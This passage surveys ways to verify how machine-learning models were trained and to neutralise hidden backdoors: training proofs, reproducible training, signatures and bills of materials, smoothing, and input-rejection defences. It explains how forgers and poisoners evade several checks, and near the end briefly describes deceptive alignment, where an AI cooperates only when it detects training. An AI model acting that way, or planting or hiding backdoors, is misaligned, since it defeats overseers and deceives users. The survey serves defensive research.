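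All three methods assume that the client knows what the trainer should do. The bank in the standard example hired a firm partly because it didn't know how to build a loan classifier. If the firm chooses the network's design, it can include a signature check and still prove that it trained the network as designed. If it chooses the data, it can include poisoned examples and still prove that it used every one. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that trainers who supply expertise are much harder to deal with, and leave the problem open.

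### Checking a training record

Proving a whole training run cryptographically takes so much computation that researchers have also looked for evidence that requires less. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning to settle disputes over who owns a model. During training, the trainer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. To check a claim, a verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training that followed it, and sees whether this leads to the next checkpoint.

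Later researchers found ways to forge proof-of-learning records. A forger who already has the finished weights can claim to have started training from a point close to them. A forger can also craft or reorder the training data so that each step moves towards the weights they want. Proof-of-learning was meant to stop only forgers who use less computation than honest training takes, and someone hiding a backdoor in a valuable model might be willing to use more.

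Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer has to convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced the model, and no forger with a feasible amount of computation should be able to do the same with a false dataset. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The trainer hashes every item of data, adds a 32-bit number and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the data and a small set of items to hold back from training.
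2. The trainer runs the training and saves checkpoints, which divide the run into segments.
3. The trainer gives the verifier the data, the code and settings, and all the checkpoints.
4. The verifier recalculates the seed and runs quick tests on every segment.
5. The verifier repeats the training for a few segments, chosen at random or because they look suspicious.

Changing one letter in one document changes the seed, which changes the initial weights and the order of all the data. A forger therefore can't choose convenient initial weights, or tailor a document to a particular point in training without changing when that document is used.

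One of the quick tests measures how far the weights moved during each segment. Another uses memorisation. Just after training on a text, a model predicts it better than the held-back texts, and this advantage slowly fades. If the trainer used the listed data, the advantage for each text should peak at the first checkpoint after the record says it was used. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, and in Pythia models with up to a billion. They then forged records for GPT-2 in four ways.

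| False record | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Two different training runs joined together | A jump in the weights, and no memory of texts from before the join |
| Invented checkpoints | No memory of the texts supposedly just used |
| Undisclosed data added to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by repeating the segment |
| Some of the listed data left out | Too few signs of memorisation |

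The quick tests needed only 1% of the data and added about 1.3% to the computation for training. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so each segment that is repeated adds nearly 6% more.

These tests are too coarse to find a backdoor, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. The smallest addition they tried was 5% of a segment, about 25 million tokens, and Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with roughly a sixtieth of that. The memorisation test can't find undisclosed documents, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. If all the poison is in one segment and the verifier repeats the training for three of the 18 segments, chosen at random, it has a one in six chance of picking the poisoned one. Even then it may miss the poison, because repeated training never gives exactly the same weights and the verifier has to tolerate small differences. A trainer could hide a small direct change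 to the weights in the same way.

The protocol also requires the trainer to show the verifier private data and weights. It doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody can hash data that doesn't exist yet. Developers now use reinforcement learning for many language models, and for those the protocol could cover only the earlier stages of training.

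### Comparing independent builds

If honest training always gave exactly the same weights, the verifier wouldn't have to tolerate any differences. Programmers already use exact comparison to check compilers, which turn source code into machine code.

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler with a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. When the corrupted compiler compiles its own clean source, it puts the backdoor into the new copy. David A. Wheeler described a check for this in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source doesn't, the second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A match shows that the suspect compiler corresponds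 to its source code, unless the unrelated compiler has a matching backdoor, but the source code itself could still be harmful.

The check works because a compiler can give the same output every time. Ordinary training doesn't, mainly because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits, it rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split each long sum into many parts, and the order in which they add the parts depends on the chip, the software and how many GPUs share the work. Training then compounds these small differences over thousands of steps.

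Developers can reduce variation between training runs by using the deterministic mode in PyTorch, a common training library. However, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. An outside auditor would therefore need the same release and platform as the trainer.

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training anyone can repeat exactly on different hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe in *OPEN-1B* how they removed each source of variation. Their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in a fixed order on every chip. It also treats very small numbers as zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so by default. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position, so the result doesn't depend on how the chips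 divide the work. The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of machines.

Gensyn published the data, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash of the model's state after each step. An auditor can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare hashes. At the reported speed and batch size, the run had about 86,000 steps, far too many for one home computer to replay, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. If volunteers replay only half of the steps, a trainer who tampered with one step has an even chance of going undetected.

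*Verde* (2025), which introduced RepOps, uses exact reproducibility to settle disputes. Several parties run the same training program, and if their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and reruns only that part. By halving the search range each time, the referee could find one step among 86,000 in about 17 comparisons. This exposes a cheating trainer as long as at least one other party is honest.

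OPEN-1B still has a problem like the one Thompson described. RepOps is proprietary, so if auditors use Gensyn's copy, a backdoor in it could affect the original training and the audit in the same way. Because RepOps specifies the order and rounding of every operation, another team could in principle write its own version and check whether the hashes match.

Exactness also slowed training. RepOps took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary PyTorch, depending on the number of machines. Donaghy and colleagues could train OPEN-1B on only about a tenth of the text used for OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and OPEN-1B scores worse on standard tests.

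*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method for models trained with 4-bit numbers. These numbers have so few digits that a GPU can often add thousands of their products without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. CertiSum uses little compute to check whether a sum is sure to be exact, and recalculates it with a slower method if not. The team trained a model with 8 billion weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical results, but only for 200 steps, far fewer than in a full training run.

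| Method | Where results match exactly | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, a training library | Repeated runs with the same setup | 2% |
| PyTorch's deterministic mode | One release on one platform | 20–30% |
| CertiSum | AMD and NVIDIA chips, different numbers of GPUs | 12–61% with larger inputs |
| RepOps | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 420–580% |

The PyTorch figure comes from *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), and the Megatron Core figure comes from Rhyner and colleagues. CertiSum's percentage is relative to ordinary 4-bit training, while RepOps used 8-bit numbers and was compared with a 16-bit baseline.

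Developers also have their own reasons to want training runs that repeat exactly. When hardware faults or software bugs silently corrupt a long run, engineers often compare it with another run. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues compare runs bit by bit because general measures, such as the average error, are too noisy to show where two runs diverged. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the whole training system for its V4 model deterministic, but outsiders would still need its training data to repeat the run.

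A perfect replay confirms that the published data produced the model, but not that the data are clean. If OPEN-1B's training text contained 250 poisoned documents, every hash would still match. An auditor could at least search the training text, which users of most models can't do because they don't have it.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Companies that won't publish their data could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they trained a model correctly. The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights and data without revealing them. The trainer then rewrites each training step as equations between whole numbers and answers random challenges about those equations. A trainer who cheated would almost certainly fail. One common technique checks a sum of a billion terms in about 30 short rounds.

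Proving how a model was trained takes an enormous amount of computation, though checking the proof takes little. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model, because it is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. *zkDL* (2023) reported proofs in under a second per training step for a network with 10 million weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image classifier.

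Researchers have reached larger models by proving only the fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that this system, now called VeriLoRA, takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. That is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The proof must cover every intermediate number in the step. For a 7-billion-weight model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, used one layer at a time.

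At these speeds, proving 1,000 fine-tuning steps would take 1.5 to 3 days, which a company might accept for an important model. If full training had the same thousandfold overhead, proving a run that normally takes a month would take about 83 years on the same hardware. A fine-tuning proof also covers only the fine-tuning, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the original model.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove each training step. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some texts, so the trainer can't tailor the weights to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The proof doesn't show which data or procedure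 produced the weights, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training. A backdoored model would get a valid certificate, since the auditor's texts would almost never contain the trigger.

These proofs are less useful against backdoors because they keep the training data secret. A proof can show that the trainer used the committed data, but any poisoned documents in it stay hidden. A system called ZkAudit partly solves this by letting auditors ask questions about the committed data later, such as how many documents contain a certain phrase, and having the trainer prove the answers. This helps only if the auditor already has some idea what the trigger is.

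### Signed models and lists of ingredients

Most people who download a model have no training record or proof to check. They can more easily check who published the model and whether anyone has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. It hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. Users check the signature and compare the listed hashes with those of their own copy. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or through Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalogue this way.

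A signature would expose a change an intruder made to a model on a download site, but not one made before signing. For example, a signature on the Juniper releases that contained the intruder's constant would have been genuine. The maker of a backdoored model can also sign it, and the signature will correctly show who released the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless.

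A bill of materials lists what went into a product. CycloneDX, a standard format for software bills of materials, has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and its entries can name the datasets a supplier used and the model it started from. If a popular pretrained model turns out to have a backdoor, companies can search these lists for products built on it. But suppliers write the lists themselves, and one who used poisoned data can leave it out. With a model like OPEN-1B, an auditor could test the list by replaying the training, because leaving out even one document would change the weights.

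## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't check how a model was trained or rely on a detector can still choose how to use the model. A bank, for example, can alter an application slightly before giving it to the model, combine the model's answers to several related questions, or refuse to act on a suspicious answer, all without knowing whether the model has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) borrows the cryptographer Or Zamir's comparison to handwashing, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

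The proofs of undetectability only concern detection, so they don't rule out neutralising a backdoor without finding it. Owners can try to do this by changing the model, but fine-tuning and pruning removed only some backdoors from image classifiers and left others almost intact. Researchers have proved more about defences that don't change the weights.

### Overwriting the trigger

The easiest defence works if the defender can guess where a trigger would be. Suppose a signature backdoor reads its signature from the last few numbers of the input. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that replacing those numbers with zeros or random values before every query disables the backdoor, because the signature never reaches the model. Similarly, a hospital could randomise the lowest bit of every pixel in a scan, a change nobody would notice.

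But the maker chooses where the signature goes, and could put it in numbers that the decision depends on. A bank can randomise the last two digits of an applicant's income with little effect on the decision, but if it randomises the whole figure, the model can no longer judge the application properly.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing disturbs the whole input, so the defender doesn't need to know where the trigger is. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and averages the model's answers. Suppose a bank's model answers −1 to reject an application and 1 to approve it, and a trigger changes the answer from −1 to 1. If the noise spoils the trigger in 95 of 100 copies, the average is −0.9 and the bank still rejects the application.

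Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a limit on how far a small trigger can move a smoothed model's output, which is the average of the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the answers lie between −1 and 1, changing the input by a distance r changes the average by at most e√2 × r/σ, or about 3.8r/σ. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.) With σ = 1, a trigger of length 0.1 can move the average by at most 0.38, which is too little to turn a firm −1 into an approval. The limit holds however the maker built the model, because two nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies.

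To choose σ, the defender must know roughly how large the trigger can be. An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger, and the defender can add more noise only until the model becomes useless on ordinary inputs. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also say that the same problem affects a related test, which flags an input if the model answers differently on most of its neighbours.

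Smoothing also makes the model less accurate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L limits how quickly the correct answer can change as the input changes. Their proof assumes inputs are spread evenly over some region.

For pictures, this theorem protects only against very small triggers. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the correct answer is −1 for some pictures and 1 for others. No two pictures are more than √d apart, so L must be at least 2/√d, and the bound on the extra error is at least 4σ. Keeping that bound to 0.1 requires a σ of at most 0.025. The theorem then protects a firm answer only against triggers shorter than about 0.0065. Changing three pixel values by one step each on the usual 0–255 scale is enough to reach that limit, and a 512-bit signature may change hundreds.

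Smoothing can work much better than this worst case suggests. Noise with a σ of 0.025 moves a typical pixel value by several steps. This scrambles the lowest bits, so a signature hidden there becomes invalid in practically every noisy copy. The defender can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy on ordinary test data instead of relying on the bound. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that several common networks would stay accurate, citing experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who developed a similar method against accidental weak spots. However, an attacker who expects the noise could write the signature using larger changes to the pixel values.

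Each answer also takes many runs of the model. By the inequality used in the proof, about 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, and about 106,000 are enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

Smoothing gives no protection if the attacker has corrupted a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax agency that buys a model to flag fraudulent returns. The supplier could make the model approve every return that resembles one favoured person's. The noisy copies of that person's return would then get the same wrong answer as the original, so averaging would not correct it. The smoothing theorem still holds, because it limits how quickly the answers change and doesn't guarantee that they are right. Tests of overall accuracy would miss the problem too, since very few returns are in that neighbourhood.

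### Asking about random inputs instead

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid the corrupted neighbourhood by querying the model at random inputs, which may be far from the input whose answer they want. They use random self-reduction, an idea from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. It works for problems where the answer for any input can be calculated from the answers for random inputs.

A model is supposed to compute f(x), the remainder when 7x is divided by 23, but a backdoor makes it return 0 instead of 12 for x = 5. The defender picks a random number r, say 9, and queries the model on x + r = 14 and r = 9. The model correctly returns 6 and 17. Because the function is linear, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r), so the defender can get the right answer for 5 without querying the model on 5, by calculating 6 − 17 = −11, which leaves a remainder of 12 after division by 23.

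The method fails if r is 0 or 5, because one of the two queries is then the corrupted input. The other 21 values of r give the right answer. Whatever x is, r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 23 numbers, so an attacker who chooses x cannot influence either query taken alone.

Repeating the calculation makes it reliable even if the model makes many errors. Each attempt queries the model twice, so if the model is wrong on 10% of inputs, an attempt fails at most 20% of the time. A majority vote over 25 attempts is then wrong at most about 0.04% of the time.

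### When inputs can't wrap around

Subtraction works here because numbers wrap around after 22, which real quantities such as incomes don't do. If inputs must lie between 0 and 1, then x = 0.9 and r = 0.5 give x + r = 1.4, a value on which nobody has tested the model. Even when x + r stays in range, its possible values are no longer equally likely, so an attacker could prepare for it.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by choosing two points on a straight line through the input:

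1. Pick a random point in the permitted region.
2. Draw a line from the input through that point to the edge of the region.
3. Pick a second point on the line, with its distance chosen so that this point, taken alone, is also equally likely to be anywhere in the region.
4. Ask the model about both points and extend the trend in its answers back to the input.
5. Repeat many times, leaving out pairs that are too close together, and take the median.

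If the model answers 14 at a point 0.9 from the input and 11 at a point 0.6 from it, the answer falls by 1 for every 0.1 closer to the input, so it should be 5 at the input itself.

This method's weakness is that it amplifies small errors. With many input values, nearly all of the region's volume is near its edge, so the two points tend to be close together and far from the input. If their distances are 0.99 and 0.98, an error of 0.01 in one answer shifts the result by about 1. In general, errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of input values, n.

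The guarantees in the table hold for every input, including those the attacker chose, except with negligible probability. They all require the inputs to be evenly distributed. δ is the error the defender will accept, and entries marked "about" leave out constants.

| Correct answers are close to | What the supplied model must achieve | What the defender gets | Labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function | Error within δ/20n on 99% of inputs | Answers within δ | None |
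| A linear function plus harmless random noise | Error within about δ/n on most inputs | Answers within about δ/n^(1/10), and correct on average | Some |
| A polynomial of degree k | Error within about δ/(nk²)^k on all but a share 1/(20k) of inputs | Answers within δ | None |
| A sum of a few heavy terms, each with weight at least τ | Average squared error of at most τ²/36 | A new model | Some |

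With 50 input values, a defender who wants answers within 1 of a linear function needs a model accurate to 0.001 on 99% of inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that margin of 1. The version for harmless noise removes consistent bias, but reduces the growth in error only by a factor of n^(1/10), which is less than 4 even for a million input values. For a polynomial of degree 3 with 50 input values, errors could grow by a factor of about 90 million. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that very fast growth is unavoidable for a closely related goal, because some polynomials are almost zero at nearly every point but equal 1 at the centre.

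### Rebuilding the whole model

The last row of the table concerns functions of yes-or-no inputs, written as 1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of its inputs. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), with weights of ½ and −½.

The defender queries the supplied model to find out which products have large weights, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from trusted data. The supplier can influence the new model only through the list of products. But leaving out a product with a large weight, or adding a false one, would require changing a weight so much that the supplied model would fail the accuracy condition. Any two sufficiently accurate models therefore lead to practically the same new model, whether or not either has a backdoor.

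This method covers shallow decision trees, but only if the supplied classifier is very accurate. For trees with 64 inputs and at most six questions per branch, the classifier can be wrong on at most about one input in 147,000. To confirm that with 95% confidence, the bank would need to test it on around 440,000 labelled records and find no errors.

These methods require the defender to know which family the intended function belongs to and how the inputs are distributed, but not the function itself. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such knowledge is necessary. If the correct answers have no structure, the answers at other inputs reveal nothing about the answer at a given input, and querying the model is no better than collecting new labelled examples.

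These function families are mostly too simple to need an outside supplier. A bank could fit a linear rule itself with roughly as many records as the rule has inputs. Companies buy models for tasks like recognising pictures, where nobody could predict the label of two pictures added together. The paper contains no experiments, and it leaves open whether the idea can extend to functions common in real data or whether it can use a neural network's structure.

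### Judging one input at a time

A defender can also accept the model but reject suspicious inputs as they arrive. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this as a game about a known class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size:

1. The attacker chooses how the inputs are distributed and picks an original function from the class.
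2. A referee draws a random input to be the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the function in full, has to say which pair it is.

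The auditor in the earlier detection game sees only the model, so a defender who also gets a specific input to judge has an advantage. The defender also needs the trigger to be random. Suppose every function in the class returns "yes" for exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that returns "yes" for it and switch to one that returns "yes" for a different input. Whether or not the function had been backdoored, the defender would see an ordinary function from the class and an input for which it returns "no".

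Because of this rule, the guarantee doesn't apply when the attacker chooses the trigger, as a supplier would if they wanted the tax agency to approve one friend's return. The oblivious defence does cover inputs that the attacker chose, but it assumes that the attacker has no control over the data.

### Why learning helps the defender

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "approve incomes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can approve or reject any one applicant, but they can't approve the poorer of two applicants and reject the richer.

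Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's chance of winning approaches certainty exactly when ε becomes much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, uses those examples to predict the output for the input being checked, and repeats this with new examples. If most predictions disagree with the function's output, the defender rejects the input.

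The number of examples must be small enough that most samples contain no altered inputs. If a backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most a one in five chance of including one. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, the proof then limits the defender's error to about 0.15%. Large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels on huge numbers of inputs, so their VC dimension is far higher and the theorem covers only much rarer triggers.

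The general method takes exponential time, but any efficient learning algorithm can replace its slow step. The table lists Christiano and colleagues' results for efficient defenders.

| Class | Efficient defence? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes | The trigger is rare enough |
| Decision trees of moderate size | Yes, as fast as running the tree once | Inputs are evenly distributed |
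| Certain random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn | Yes | Everyone can query a shared random function |
| All circuits of moderate size | No | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Circuits of moderate size with few layers | Unknown | |

The negative result uses a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key. The attacker makes a copy of the key that works for every input except the trigger, writes a program that uses this copy and gives a wrong answer for the trigger, and then obfuscates the program. The defender can't calculate the right answer for the trigger or see that the program treats it differently. Neural networks can imitate such programs, so no efficient defence can work for all networks. However, ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like this.

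### Counting the questions in a decision tree

With decision trees, a defender can do better than learning the function again. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If inputs are uniformly distributed, each test halves the share that continues along a branch, so changing the answer only for a very rare trigger takes a long branch. The defender therefore rejects any input that goes through too many tests.

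For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 branches and the defender rejects any input that needs 20 or more questions. Each branch that long receives at most about one input in a million, so the original tree triggers a false alarm on at most 0.1% of inputs. Now suppose a backdoor changes at most one answer in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's branch in both, so those two branches must have at least 40 questions in total. Because the trigger is random, its branch in the original tree almost always has fewer than 20. Its branch in the backdoored tree must then have more than 20, so the defender rejects the trigger.

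This threshold might miss a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, since such a backdoor would need only two branches of ten questions. Ordinary testing would probably miss it too.

Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic, because they examine how the model reaches its answer. They hoped a similar defence would work for logical formulas, by checking whether any part receives an unusual combination of values. But Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every part receives only common combinations, even on the trigger. Simplifying the formula exposes the backdoor, so a defence might have to do that first.

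### What language models would require

None of the three papers tests its defence on a language model. Smoothing needs inputs that can change by small amounts, but a prompt is made of discrete words. A company could paraphrase each prompt several times and compare the answers, which might remove a fixed trigger phrase but would probably preserve a trigger based on meaning. The oblivious defence would need a way to calculate the answer to one prompt from the answers to random others, and nobody has proposed how to do this for tasks like writing an essay.

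Christiano and colleagues also doubt that learning-based defences would help with deceptive alignment, the problem that led them to study backdoors as an analogy. In deceptive alignment, an AI system cooperates when it detects signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. No referee picks the trigger at random in that case. Training produced the behaviour, so a new model trained in a similar way might acquire it too.

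They see more promise in mechanistic defences and in giving the defender information about how the model was made. In their negative example, a defender with the original secret key could calculate the right answer for any input and catch the trigger immediately.
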